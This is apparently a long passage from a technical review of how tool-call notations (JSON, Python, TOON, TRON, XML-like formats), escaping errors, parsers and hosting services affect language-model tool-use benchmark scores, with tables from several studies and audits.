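| GPT-5.4-mini | 79.3 | 55.0 | −24.3 |
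| GPT-5.4 | 79.3 | 81.9 | +2.6 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 76.1 | 80.3 | +4.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 72.2 | 82.8 | +10.6 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 73.5 | 84.1 | +10.6 |
| **Mean** | **78.6** | **77.0** | **−1.7** |

The paper's main result is that code matched or beat JSON for 11 of the 14 models. The mean across all 14 is still lower for code, because the three losses add up to 71.0 points and the ten gains to 47.5. Without the three models that lost, the mean rises from 78.0 in JSON to 82.3 in code.

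The median change is a gain of only 2.1 points, or six or seven items, and the margin of error on each score is about four or five points. If code and JSON were equally good, a split at least as uneven as ten gains to three losses would still occur about 9% of the time.

GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-5.6-Terra gained the most from code, but their JSON scores were oddly low. They scored 72.2 and 73.5, well below GPT-4o, a model from 2024. With code, they scored about as well as GPT-4o did in JSON. The newer models are unlikely to be worse at choosing tools, so something in the native JSON condition probably lowered their scores, and the paper doesn't identify it. The code condition also changed how the prompt described the tools, so even a real gain may not come from writing Python.

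### Line breaks that never reached Python

The three models that lost 20 to 27 points all wrote scripts containing the two characters `\n` where there should have been a line break. Python rejects such a script, so the item scores zero. Scripts that fit on one line were unaffected.

This looks like an escaping error. Escaping means marking a character so that a parser treats it as data. In the code condition, the model doesn't hand its program straight to Python. It puts the program in a shell command, and the command is an argument of a native tool call, which is normally JSON. A JSON string can't contain a raw line break, so the model has to write `\n`, which the JSON parser converts. These two calls differ by one backslash:

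```
{"command": "python3 -c 'import json\nprint(json.dumps(5))'"}
{"command": "python3 -c 'import json\\nprint(json.dumps(5))'"}
```

Python receives two lines of code from the first. In the second, the JSON parser reads `\\` as an escaped backslash, so Python receives a single line with a stray `\n` in the middle. This is the most likely mechanism, but it is unconfirmed because Patel and colleagues don't print the raw calls. Their prompt may have made the error more likely by telling models to use real line breaks instead of `\n`, which is the correct way to write a line break in JSON.

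Patel and colleagues interpret the failure as a gap in capability, since GPT-5-nano wrote correct scripts with the same prompt. They also argue that success with code depends on a model's generation. But GPT-5.4-mini, which failed, came out seven months after GPT-5-nano.

Other results in the paper make a general lack of coding skill unlikely. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini both scored 100% with code in a test that needed between 7 and 48 independent calls. In another test, the researchers added irrelevant tools until the prompt described 128 tools, and scores with code rose from 45.2% to 80.6% for GPT-5.4-mini and from 51.6% to 74.2% for GPT-4o. Irrelevant tools can't improve a model's coding skill, so the failures must depend on something more incidental.

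Developers who use this interface still need a model that escapes code correctly. But GPT-4.1's fall from 81.9% to 62.1% is confounded by format, so it doesn't show that the model chooses tools badly or that code suits it poorly. Researchers could check this by repairing the line breaks in the stored scripts and running them again. If the repair only brought the three models back to their JSON scores, the mean for code would be 82.0%, above the 78.6% for JSON. A tool that accepts free text, such as OpenAI's custom tools, would avoid the JSON layer.

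### How much escaping can cost

In *QuoteBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of check on shell commands. Each of their 56 tasks requires one command, and many involve awkward text, such as a file that must contain quotation marks, backticks and dollar signs. They stored the commands from eight model configurations and ran each command twice, once directly and once inside another pair of double quotation marks for a second shell to interpret.

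The extra layer lowered success by 55 to 73 points, although the commands were identical. When the software escaped each command before inserting it, all 448 results matched those of the direct runs. Similarly, pasting the commands into a JSON string without escaping lowered success by 52 to 66 points, while using a correct JSON encoder, which does the escaping, caused no loss.

Models that write the JSON themselves can also do well. In a separate test of six models, Li and colleagues compared plain commands with commands inside native tool calls. With tool calls, five models scored within four points of their plain-command results, and Gemini-3.5-Flash scored ten points lower.

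Models differ much more in how well they handle escaping than in how well they write commands. When Li and colleagues told the models about the extra quotation marks, GPT-5.6-Sol's success in the two-layer test rose from 30.4% to 91.1%. Qwen3.5-27B stayed at 30.4%, although 85.7% of its commands had worked when run directly. A test that requires escaping would therefore rank these two models mainly by that skill.

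An earlier test by Paul Gauthier, the developer of the coding assistant Aider, measured how much JSON output lowers models' performance on longer pieces of code. *LLMs are bad at returning code in JSON* (Willison, 2024) reports the results. Models solved programming problems and returned their code either in a Markdown code block or inside a JSON response. The scores are averages of five runs.

| Model | Markdown | JSON |
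|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.5 | 54.1 |
| DeepSeek-Coder V2 | 60.6 | 51.1 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 60.0 | 59.6 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 60.8 | 57.6 |

Gauthier recommends Markdown because it avoids nested quotation marks. With the JSON schema enforced, the August version of GPT-4o scored 56.9. Parse failures can't explain that loss, but code inside a valid string can still be escaped incorrectly. Aider's *GPT code editing benchmarks*, an earlier post, suggests that a complex format takes the model's attention away from the code. Pass rates alone can't show which explanation is right.

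These losses come from programs with many lines and quotation marks. They are weak evidence about ordinary tool calls like the Berlin call, which has one short value and nothing to escape.

### What programs add to tool calls

Patel and colleagues also tested chains of 2 to 20 calls, in which each call depends on the one before. In one item, the model has to find the circumference of a circle with radius 7 and use it as the side of a square. A script from the paper, slightly shortened, does this:

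```
f1 = geometry_circumference(radius=7)
circ = 2 * math.pi * 7
f2 = geometry_square_perimeter(side=circ)
```

The script calls the first tool but never uses its result. It calculates the circumference with its own formula, because the test's functions only return their arguments. The item is still scored as correct because the script makes the two expected calls. The test therefore doesn't measure whether a model can pass a result from one tool to another, as it would have to do with a value it can't calculate itself, such as a booking number or today's price.

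Code had no overall advantage on these 52 items, although the arithmetic may also favor it. If the tool doesn't supply the circumference, a model that makes native calls has to work it out itself, while a model that writes code can leave the calculation to Python. Six models did better with code, seven did worse, and the mean was 85.3% with code and 87.9% with JSON. GPT-4.1 fell from 98.1% with JSON to 40.4% with code, which Patel and colleagues again attribute to line breaks.

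The benefit of a loop is clearer when a model has to make many independent calls. Claude Sonnet 5 made every required native call when there were up to 70, but it began to leave some out at 72 and failed every item at 100. With code, it made all 100 calls. GPT-5.6-Sol made 100 native calls, so JSON itself doesn't impose this limit.

Yang, Yu and Desell (2026), in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, tested two complete commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, in three versions: with their usual tools, with a command line but no editing tools, and with only a tool that runs code. Each agent attempted 93 computing tasks and 100 repairs to existing software, three times in each version. The table compares the code-only version with the cheaper of the other two.

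| Tasks | Agent | Change in pass rate (points) | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | Claude Code | 0.0 | −24.6% |
| Computing | Codex | +2.5 | −6.7% |
| Software repair | Claude Code | −1.7 | +14.4% |
| Software repair | Codex | +0.3 | −19.9% |

None of the changes in pass rate was statistically significant, and neither were the two smaller changes in cost. The experiment provides little evidence about JSON syntax, because the agents could run code in every version and the single tool still received its program through a tool call. It suggests that when an agent can write programs, removing its other tools affects cost more than pass rate.

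### Changing only the syntax

An experiment can isolate the effect of syntax only if its Python calls can do no more than its JSON calls. *Harness Tax for GUI Agents* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) came close to this. It tested eight models on 55 desktop computer tasks, with actions such as clicking and typing. Each model wrote its actions as native calls, as JSON in a code block or as function calls in a Python block. The test program parsed the Python without running it, so loops and variables gave no advantage.

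Neither notation was better in general. For Kimi K3, changing the syntax changed the score by an average of 21 points. For Qwen3.8 Flash Next, switching from native calls to Python lowered the score by 2.1 points when a single tool covered all actions, but raised it by 14.5 points when each action had its own function. A fixed disadvantage of JSON would not explain this reversal.

A small formatting error made the same Qwen model fail a task that involved inserting an audio file into a presentation. The click function required two whole numbers, but the model put each one in a list and wrote `x=[780], y=[126]`. The program rejected this three times and ended the run with a score of zero before the model had clicked anything. In a rerun with error messages, the model made a similar mistake, corrected it on the next attempt and completed the task. Across all tasks, when the first reply for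 a decision was invalid, error messages led to a valid one within three attempts 98.7% of the time.

### Compact notations: TOON and TRON

Kutschka and Geiger tested the opposite case, two notations that are shorter than JSON but much less common. TOON drops most quotation marks and braces and writes similar items as a table. TRON keeps JSON's punctuation but names the fields once, in a class. Here is a search result with two properties in each:

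```
JSON:  {"properties": [{"id": 1, "city": "Berlin", "price": 90},
                       {"id": 2, "city": "Berlin", "price": 75}]}

TOON:  properties[2]{id,city,price}:
         1,Berlin,90
         2,Berlin,75

TRON:  class A: id,city,price
       {"properties":[A(1,"Berlin",90),A(2,"Berlin",75)]}
```

The study ran four benchmarks on four open-weight models, one of them both with and without a reasoning step. It separated reading from writing. In the first experiment, tool descriptions and results were in the new notation, but the model still wrote its calls in JSON. In the second, it wrote its calls in the new notation too. These are the BFCL scores from the first experiment:

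| Model | JSON | TOON input | TRON input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 88.8 | 52.7 | 82.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 93.0 | 90.2 | 66.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 93.3 | 63.1 | 49.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 82.7 | 51.1 | 42.3 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 85.5 | 81.5 | 76.9 |

Every model did worse with both compact notations, so less punctuation didn't help. Mistral-Small's score fell from 89% to 53% simply because the tool descriptions were in TOON. Reasoning made up for most of the loss in Qwen's TOON score, perhaps because the model could work out the structure before it answered.

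Mistral's loss may not be due only to difficulty reading TOON. Its score was slightly higher, at 57.1, when it also wrote its calls in TOON. Reading one notation and writing another may itself have been difficult, as in the mixed conditions that Shi and colleagues tested.

For most models, however, writing the new notation caused further losses. Llama-4-Scout fell from 81.5 to 55.9 with TOON, and Qwen with reasoning from 90.2 to 57.7. The worst results were on items that need several calls at once, where most combinations of model and notation scored close to zero. Kutschka and Geiger suggest that models trained mainly on JSON calls can't reliably reproduce the structure of parallel calls in another notation. TOON adds another difficulty because a list begins with the number of its entries, so the model has to state how many calls it will make before it writes the first.

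In longer tasks, a parse failure also lengthened the conversation, because the model had to try again and each attempt added more reasoning, another call and another response. On MCP-Universe, a benchmark of multi-turn tasks, Qwen with reasoning used 41% more tokens writing TOON than writing JSON, and its score fell from 5.7 to 1.1.

The largest reported saving comes from Kutschka and Geiger, who found that TRON input reduced token use by 27% for Qwen without reasoning, averaged over the four benchmarks. More than half of that saving comes from BFCL, where the model used 60% fewer tokens but its score dropped from 93.3 to 49.6. For the other models, TRON made BFCL runs longer, so Qwen's saving there probably came from shorter replies rather than a more efficient notation.

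### What familiarity explains and what it leaves open

Familiarity with a format would explain the strong JSON scores of closed models in the CodeAct study, the good results with Python, and the losses with TOON and TRON. It would also explain why the best notation differs between models, since their developers train them differently. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes training on nine combinations of formats for tool descriptions and tool calls. About half of the training used XML calls. A test that accepts only JSON therefore partly measures the developer's choice of training formats.

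But none of these studies measured how often a model had seen each notation. They mostly infer familiarity from what is common in public text, or from the scores themselves. Inferring it from the scores is circular if the same scores are then used as evidence that familiarity improves performance.

Training experiments give more direct evidence. Wang and colleagues trained two small models on a mixture of data, with and without examples of code actions included. On new tasks that called for code, the examples raised scores from 15.5 to 20.4 for the Llama-based model and from 23.0 to 32.4 for the Mistral-based one. On two tests that used text actions, the examples gave no consistent benefit, and one score fell by 11 points. This suggests that practice in one notation doesn't automatically carry over to another. But the examples also gave the models practice at the tasks themselves, so notation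 wasn't the only thing that changed.

Familiarity with a format doesn't explain every result. Mistral-Small did much better with the unfamiliar notations on MCPToolBenchPP, a benchmark with long tool descriptions. It scored 8.3 with JSON, and gained 13 points with TOON input and 17 with TRON. Kutschka and Geiger suggest that the shorter descriptions distracted the model less. Familiarity doesn't explain escaping errors either, because JSON, shell commands and Python are all common in training data, and the difficulty comes from putting one inside another.

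A stronger experiment would train a separate copy of one model for each notation, using the same tool-use examples, and then test every copy in every notation. If familiarity alone explained the differences, each copy would do best in the notation it was trained on, and the copies would score about equally well in their own notations. If JSON itself lowered performance, the copy trained on JSON would score lower in JSON than the other copies did in their own notations. General training would still make the model more familiar with JSON and Python than with TOON, so a lower score for JSON would be especially good evidence that the notation itself is the problem.

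## Run records and audits: when the parser causes the failure

Unlike an average score, the record of a run often shows why a model failed, because it contains the model's replies and what the software did with them. In November 2026, a benchmark of everyday, office and technical tasks gave one small model a score of zero. The run records show that 60 of the model's 72 attempts ended with a tool call that the server didn't recognize as one.

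It is unclear how common such failures are. A 2026 audit of four tool-use benchmarks found many wrong verdicts and attributed none to parsing, but its method would have missed most parse failures. Comparisons of the same model across hosting companies suggest that the software around a model often affects its tool calls.

### A score of zero on AGIBenchmark

*AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models on 24 tasks, such as rebooking a train journey, matching invoices to orders and fixing a software bug. The models ran on Ollama, a program that serves models locally and extracts tool calls from their text. Each model made 72 attempts because the tasks came in several versions. An attempt ended as soon as Ollama found no tool call in a model's reply.

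Nemotron-3-nano, a model with four billion parameters, completed none of the tasks. Of its 72 attempts, 64 ended with a reply that the test recorded as text without a tool call, five with a parsing error and three with a submitted answer. In 60 of the 64 text replies, the model had written a tool call in an XML-like form, with an opening tag followed by tags for the function and its parameters. The other four were JSON objects with arguments but no tool name.

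Ollama parsed the calls in 202 of Nemotron's 277 replies (73%). But a single unreadable reply ended the attempt, and the reference solutions need 10 to 18 calls. If each reply holds one call and has a 73% chance of parsing, ten replies in a row will parse about 4% of the time. On this rough estimate, even a model that always chose the right call would complete about one of the 24 tasks at best. Nemotron's score of zero is therefore almost no evidence about its skill with tools.

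The model might still have done badly with a better parser. Its XML-like calls often broke off after the tool's name or one parameter, and Zhu and colleagues don't report how many were complete enough to run. Gemma 4 E4B, another small model, had no runs that ended with a text-only message, yet it completed only three tasks in the basic version of the test.

The parsing problem also distorted Nemotron's other results. It got a perfect score for following each task's rules, because those rules forbid certain actions and it took very few actions of any kind. The benchmark also measures how models respond to ambiguous tool replies, but Nemotron never got far enough to receive one.

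Three other models often ended their attempts with text-only replies, mostly for a different reason:

| Model | Text-only endings | Unparsed tool call | Other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-nano 4B | 64 | 64 | 0 |
| North-mini-code-1.0 | 53 | 0 | 53 |
| LFM2.5 8B | 29 | 3 | 26 |
| LFM2.5 24B | 15 | 0 | 15 |

Nemotron, North-mini-code and the 8B version of LFM2.5 completed none of the basic tasks, so they have the same score in the main results. Only the stored replies show that Nemotron had been trying to call tools.

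### Why the researchers kept the score

Zhu and colleagues fixed the stopping rule before collecting any data so that they couldn't adjust it to suit the results. They allowed reruns only for infrastructure faults, such as a server error, and counted a text-only reply as the model's own behavior, so they left Nemotron's scores unchanged.

The paper recommends treating each score as a result for a whole configuration, including the model, the Ollama version, the agent software and the output limits. On this reading, Nemotron's score of zero mainly measures how well its call format matches the parser in Ollama 0.40.14. The paper also repeats its main comparisons without Nemotron. Correcting a piece of information partway through a task lowered completion by an average of 8.9 percentage points with Nemotron included and 9.5 without it, so the parsing problem barely affected that finding.

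Keeping the rule protected the study from biased changes, but it left the model's ability unmeasured. A separately reported rerun with a parser that accepts the XML-like form would have measured that ability without biasing the study. The team had run 861 automated checks and a full pilot beforehand, but the pilot used a different model, so it couldn't reveal a mismatch between Nemotron and Ollama.

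### How benchmarks label failed calls

Benchmarks have recorded format failures separately since at least 2023. *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 models in eight environments and classified each attempt by how it ended. "Invalid format" meant the model hadn't followed the format instructions. "Invalid action" meant it had followed them but chosen an action the environment didn't allow. The table gives the percentage of attempts that ended in each way.

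| Environment | Invalid format | Invalid action | Turn limit or repetition | Ended normally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | 53.3 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 37.9 |
| Card game | 38.5 | 10.2 | 0.0 | 51.2 |
| Web shopping | 17.2 | 0.0 | 27.8 | 54.9 |
| Household tasks | 0.0 | 64.1 | 22.1 | 13.1 |
| Web browsing | 0.0 | 8.4 | 35.0 | 56.6 |
| Operating system | 0.0 | 0.9 | 23.9 | 75.0 |
| Knowledge graph | 0.0 | 0.0 | 67.9 | 30.1 |
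| Puzzles | 0.0 | 0.0 | 82.5 | 14.0 |

The same models produced no format failures in five environments but failed on format in 53.3% of their database attempts. Liu and colleagues explain that the database test checked the format strictly and did not allow retries. They also suggest that the required format resembled one that some models had seen in training, and that these models used the familiar version instead. The 53.3% failure rate therefore partly reflects the checking rule.

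Which of the two labels a failure gets also depends on the software. In the household tasks, a model has to pick an action from a list. If it describes a permitted action in its own words, a strict program may record an invalid action even if the choice was sensible. The published percentages don't separate such cases from real mistakes.

Some newer benchmarks use broader labels. *ToolFailBench* (2026) records "Tool-Skip" whenever a model doesn't produce a valid call that runs. That label would cover all 64 of Nemotron's text-only endings, as well as cases where a model never tried to use a tool. *UniACE* (2026) has a separate category for parsing failures, defined as output that "could not be parsed", but the category doesn't distinguish text that a different parser could have read.

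A model can score zero without running. Tang and Zheng (2026) found in *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model* that Ollama rejects requests that include tools for Phi-3 and Gemma-3 before the model produces any text. Their test program didn't save the reason for the rejection, so an analyst with only its output could have concluded that these models never made a valid call.

### An audit of four benchmarks

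In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues checked official verdicts against human judgment. Their July 2026 audit covers BFCL, τ²-Bench (an agent serves a simulated customer), and two benchmarks with large tool collections, LiveMCPBench and *MCP-Atlas* (2026). They ran one model on each benchmark and saved its calls, the tools' responses and the final answer. Three experts then judged from these records whether the model had done what the user wanted. The review took 89 hours, or about 11 minutes per task.

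| Benchmark | How it scores | Tasks | Wrong verdicts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | Database state and text checks | 112 | 11 | 9.8% |
| BFCL | Call structure and simulated state | 200 | 40 | 20.0% |
| *MCP-Atlas* | Language model as judge | 89 | 12 | 13.5% |
| LiveMCPBench | Language model as judge | 95 | 29 | 30.5% |
| **Total** | | **496** | **92** | **18.5%** |

The paper doesn't list parse failures as a cause, but it also doesn't break down all 92 wrong verdicts by cause. Of those verdicts, 41 come from the two benchmarks that use a language model as judge. Problems on these benchmarks include judges that give credit for work the model didn't do and scoring criteria that change from run to run. On LiveMCPBench, 23 complete runs of the same set-up produced scores from 57.9% to 76.8%.

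Strict matching rules could therefore explain mainly the other 51 wrong verdicts. In BFCL, some came from differences in punctuation, or from comparing a whole stored object when only a few of its fields mattered. The paper doesn't report how many. In one τ²-Bench task, a user cancels two flight reservations and asks what the remaining ones cost. The model answered $708, the correct sum of $402 and $306, but the test searched its reply for "1628", a total that included the canceled flights. A looser text match wouldn't have helped, because the reference answer was wrong.

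Three of the 11 wrong verdicts on τ²-Bench were passes the model hadn't earned. In one, a user wanted to return two orders, and the model transferred the user to a human without starting the return. The database stayed the same, which matched the test's expected result, so the model passed.

The audit thus provides little evidence that format causes wrong verdicts, but it was poorly suited to finding parse failures. If a parser misses a call, the tool doesn't run and the user's task stays undone, so the benchmark records a failure and an expert who looks at the outcome agrees. For example, a second scoring program checked all 1,080 AGIBenchmark attempts and gave the same result as the first on every goal, including all of Nemotron's failures.

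BFCL's records may include parser failures that aren't identified as such. In a sample of 50 longer tasks, 25 failed, five of them labeled "empty turn". The paper doesn't report whether the model wrote nothing in those turns or wrote a call that the parser missed.

The audit has two other limits. The benchmarks didn't all use the same model, so their error rates aren't a reliable way to rank them. The paper also introduces the team's own benchmark, which gave the researchers an interest in finding faults in existing ones.

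### The same model on different hosts

Anyone can run an open-weight model, and many companies sell access to the same one. Moonshot AI, which developed the open-weight model Kimi K2, received complaints that the model's tool calls worked better on some services than on others. Moonshot's *K2 Vendor Verifier* therefore sends the same 4,000 requests to each service and compares the replies with those from Moonshot's own service.

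It reports trigger similarity, which measures how closely a service matches Moonshot's own service in when it calls a tool, and schema accuracy, which is the share of returned calls that fit the tool's schema. These are some of the results for the K2-0905 version in November 2025. vLLM is a free program for running models, and the others are commercial services.

| Service | Calls returned | Valid calls | Schema accuracy | Trigger similarity |
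|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,274 | 1,274 | 100% | Reference |
| Fireworks | 1,453 | 1,453 | 100% | At least 80% |
| vLLM | 1,325 | 1,007 | 76.0% | At least 80% |
| Together | 1,266 | 911 | 72.0% | At least 80% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 1,042 | 100% | 69.5% |
| Nebius | 644 | 544 | 84.5% | 50.6% |

Moonshot sells access to its own models, so it benefits when competitors look unreliable. But OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many hosts, reports similar differences. Clark (2025), in *Provider Variance*, describes checks on billions of tool calls from OpenRouter's customers. Hosts of the same model differed in how often it called tools and how many of its calls were valid, by more than standard benchmarks suggested. OpenRouter has published only samples of these data.

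vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer's account of getting K2-0905 to work, explains how such differences arise. In the first test, vLLM returned only 218 valid calls, while Moonshot's service returned 1,286. The engineer found three faults:

1. **A missing cue.** A chat template is the code that arranges a conversation into the form the model saw in training. Kimi's template needed a setting that adds a marker to open the model's turn. For security reasons, vLLM passed on only settings that the template had declared, so it dropped this one. The prompt stopped after the user's message, and the model continued it with plain text.
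2. **Stray symbols in the prompt.** vLLM converted empty messages into lists. The template expected text, so it copied the lists into the prompt, brackets and quotation marks included.
3. **A strict parser.** Kimi labels its calls in the form `functions.search:2`. When earlier messages used other labels, the model sometimes wrote `search:2` instead. The parser looked for the full stop, didn't find one and discarded the whole call.

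Only the third fault is a parser failure. The first, which caused most of the losses, changed what the model wrote. A log of only the replies would show the model answering in prose without calling its tools, and no parser could recover a call from that text. The engineer had to inspect the complete prompt to find the cause.

After the repairs, vLLM returned 1,007 valid calls (the post also gives the figure as 971), but schema accuracy fell from 88% of 248 returned calls to 76% of 1,325. Like conditional accuracy, schema accuracy excludes calls that the software failed to recognize, so it can be high even when most calls are missing.

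Most of the remaining errors were calls to tools that weren't included in the request, such as an image generator from earlier in the conversation. Moonshot's service uses constrained decoding to prevent such calls. Its 100% result therefore reflects both the model and this safeguard, which accounts for part of the gap between services.

Constrained decoding can also suppress tool calls. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that every open-weight model tested stopped calling tools when the software also enforced a structured output format, because the software blocked the tokens that a tool call needs.

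Some differences between hosts have causes other than templates and parsers. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, a later post, attributes many of the odd benchmark scores that users reported to wrong sampling settings, which control how randomly the model picks its words. OpenRouter's *Auto Exacto* reports that the gaps between hosts are largest just after a model's release, and that Kimi K2 needed weeks of further work even though its developer had prepared code for vLLM in advance.

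### Could the host explain Kimi K2's result?

In the NLT study, Johnson and colleagues ran all their open-weight models through Together, the service with the lowest schema accuracy in Moonshot's K2-0905 results. The host may therefore have caused part of Kimi K2's low score with native calls, though no source has tested this. NLT's plain-text checklist doesn't depend on the host's tool-call parser, so a parser fault would lower only the native score. The researchers repeated any request that returned an error, but a host that misses a call may return ordinary text and no error.

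The evidence for this is indirect. Moonshot tested a later version of Kimi K2, and many of the faults it measured couldn't occur in the NLT study, where the tools took no arguments and there were no earlier messages. A prompt without the cue for the model's turn would probably have damaged the checklist replies too. The remaining possible causes are a parser fault or an error in how the host presented the tools to the model.

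Researchers could test the hypothesis by sending the 32 messages to Together and to Moonshot's own service on the same day, with the same prompts, and saving the unparsed output. The service has probably changed since 2025, so a good result now wouldn't rule out an earlier fault.

### What a stored reply can't settle

When a test needs only one reply per item, running a second parser on the stored replies can produce a complete new score, as it did for Wang and Sang's BFCL replies.

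Rescoring saved replies with a new parser doesn't work for longer tasks, because each reply depends on what happened before it. Even if a new parser could read all 60 of Nemotron's XML-like calls, the log would show only the next action in each attempt, not how the tool would have responded or what the model would have done afterwards. Only three of its 72 attempts ran to completion, ending with a submitted answer, and the records alone can't show how many of the other 69 would have succeeded.

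Logs provide even less information about how a model would perform in another format, because a new format changes the prompt as well as the reply. Tang and Zheng found that listing the tools as text in the prompt, while keeping the native interface, recovered many of the missing calls for models that Ollama accepts. But when they replaced native calls with one text format for every model, Llama-3.2 made fewer valid calls. Nemotron would therefore need two new runs. The first, with a parser that reads its XML-like calls, would measure how much the original parser lowered its score. The second, with a different call format, would be compared with the first to measure the effect of the format.

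## How benchmark designers choose and report a format

Benchmark designers must choose a call format before they know which models will be tested, and each policy makes some comparisons fair and others misleading. Some designers require one strict format for every model, while others use each model's native function calling. Some accept loosely written calls, score format compliance separately, or test several formats and report how much the scores vary.

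Benchmark designers disagree mainly about whether writing valid JSON is part of tool-use skill. The answer depends on whether a score is meant to predict how a model will perform in deployed software or to measure how well it plans and chooses tools.

### One strict format for every model

Luo, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested models in *MCP-Universe* on 231 tasks that use live services such as Google Maps and GitHub. They ran the models as ReAct agents, so every model wrote its actions under the same labels. This format gives all models the same instructions, allows the benchmark to include models without native tool calling, and makes the scores independent of any provider's tool-call parser.

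Of the benchmark's 84 checking programs, 48 look up the current answer while the test runs, 32 use a fixed answer, and four check the format. According to Kutschka and Geiger, a task counts as solved only if all its checks succeed, so a format error can fail a task the model otherwise completed. In August 2025, GPT-5 solved 43.7% of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 29.4%. These totals can't show how much of the 14-point gap comes from greater familiarity with the ReAct format.

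Any strict format favors models trained on it, and a format that is correct in one test can be an error in another. API-Bank, a tool-use benchmark from 2023, expects calls inside square brackets. In *Attributing Structured-Output Gains in Function Calling*, Chen, Chen and Kong (2026) added an instruction to write BFCL-style JSON instead, and the share of calls that matched the reference fell by between 19 and 55 percentage points on the same tasks.

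### Native function calling

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents that serve a simulated customer of a shop or an airline. It mainly uses native function calling, the format that a model's developer trained it on and that the developer's customers use, so the model should lose few points because of an unfamiliar template.

However, the models no longer receive the same text, and the score reflects both the model and the service. Some models also have no native interface. Llama-3 was the only model in *τ-bench* without one, so its result must come from a different method. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* had a related problem with the Velvet models. Their developer had reportedly trained them to call tools, but the researchers couldn't find out what format the calls take.

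*τ-bench* compares the shop's or airline's database with the expected result and searches the agent's messages for required information. It doesn't score the text of the calls. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, but can do only one of these. The agent passes if it returns the bottle, makes no other change and mentions two amounts, 54.04 and 41.64. It can look up records in any order and word its messages freely, but it fails if the software can't read the call that returns the bottle.

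Yao and colleagues also report the chance that an agent succeeds in all of several attempts at the same task. GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks in a single attempt, but its chance of succeeding in all eight attempts was about 25%. Occasional format errors have a large effect on this measure. If unreadable calls ruined a random 5% of attempts, the single-attempt score would fall by a twentieth and the eight-attempt score by about a third (1 − 0.95⁸).

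### Lenient parsing and scoring by meaning

A lenient test gives credit for the right decision even if the model doesn't follow the requested format. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a study of when models choose to act, uses 116 BFCL requests and asks for tool calls on a line that starts with `CALL:`. It also counts a reply that calls one of the right functions without this prefix. The prefix hardly matters here, because the study measures only whether the model acts. But this rule might also count a reply that quotes a call while explaining why the model won't make it.

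Chen, Chen and Kong use a narrower rule. Their strict scorer for 300 BFCL items expects the keys `name` and `arguments`, so it accepts the first of these calls and rejects the second:

```
{"name": "math.gcd", "arguments": {"a": 12, "b": 18}}
{"function_name": "math.gcd", "parameters": {"a": 12, "b": 18}}
```

Their tolerant scorer accepts both but still rejects a wrong tool, a missing argument or a call with a different structure. The researchers applied both scorers to the same replies, so any difference between the scores comes from the scoring rule.

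This small change in the rule can reverse a ranking. With the basic prompt, Qwen3-1.7B scored 50.7 under the strict rule and the larger Qwen3-4B scored 42.0. Adding a prompt that stated the expected keys raised the 4B model's strict score to 62.3 but lowered its tolerant score by 9.0 points. Since a tolerant score can't be lower than a strict one, the 4B model's tolerant score was at least 62.3 with the added prompt and at least 71.3 without it. The 1.7B model's tolerant score without the added prompt was about 51, assuming that the model rarely used the wrong keys once the prompt stated them. The larger model was therefore about 20 points better under the tolerant rule, and its low strict score came mostly from using the wrong names for two keys. These results come from the researchers' own scorer, not BFCL's official one.

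Lenient scoring can give credit to calls that would fail in real software, so designers have to decide how much variation to accept. Patel and colleagues ignore capitalization and punctuation when they compare arguments. This is harmless for city names, but it makes the version numbers 1.10 and 11.0 match, because both become 110.

*ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) checks whether a model reaches certain intermediate and final milestones, whatever steps it takes to get there. Unlike a check of only the final state, milestones can show how far a model got before it failed. But a missed call can still keep the model from reaching the next milestone.

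### Format compliance as a separate score

*ToolEyes* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2024) scored ten models on 382 requests, with a library of 568 tools. It required the ReAct format and gave each model five scores. One of these, format alignment, is the share of tool-calling rounds in which the model followed the required format. The tool selection score covers only those rounds, so it is a form of conditional accuracy and lets readers distinguish poor formatting from poor tool choice.

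The overall score combines them again, because it is the mean of all five. Suppose a model scores 60% on the other four measures. Its overall score is 68% if every round has a valid format and 58% if only half do. The real loss could be larger, because malformed rounds also count toward the limit of nine rounds per request.

The three LLaMA-2 models had overall scores of 13.6 (7B), 18.0 (13B) and 5.3 (70B), from which Ye and colleagues conclude that greater size can make tool use worse. But the overall score is the mean of five scores, one of which is for following the format. With a mean of 5.3, the 70B model's format score can't exceed about 26, so at least about 74% of its tool-calling rounds broke the format. Its last place is therefore weak evidence that it plans or chooses tools badly.

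The prompts also differed: those for open models without tool training included five worked examples, and those for the other models included none. Vicuna-7B scored 38.8 and OpenAI's text-davinci-003 scored 39.7. When the OpenAI model was also given five examples, it led Vicuna-7B by 15 points. Examples demonstrate both the format and the task, so it is unclear which of the two the OpenAI model had needed help with.

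### Several formats and the spread between them

*Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) measures the gap between a model's best and worst results across five types of prompt template, both for accuracy and for the share of replies that parse. The study tests four models on seven sets of questions, without tools, and collects 1,000 replies for each combination of model, question set and template, or 140,000 in total. It pads the prompts to the same number of characters to limit differences in length. Sensitivity to format varied sharply between models.

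Publishing the range of scores across formats lets readers see whether one model's lead over another is larger than the effect of changing the format. T-Eval has scores in two formats, but its ranking uses their average, which hides the difference between them.

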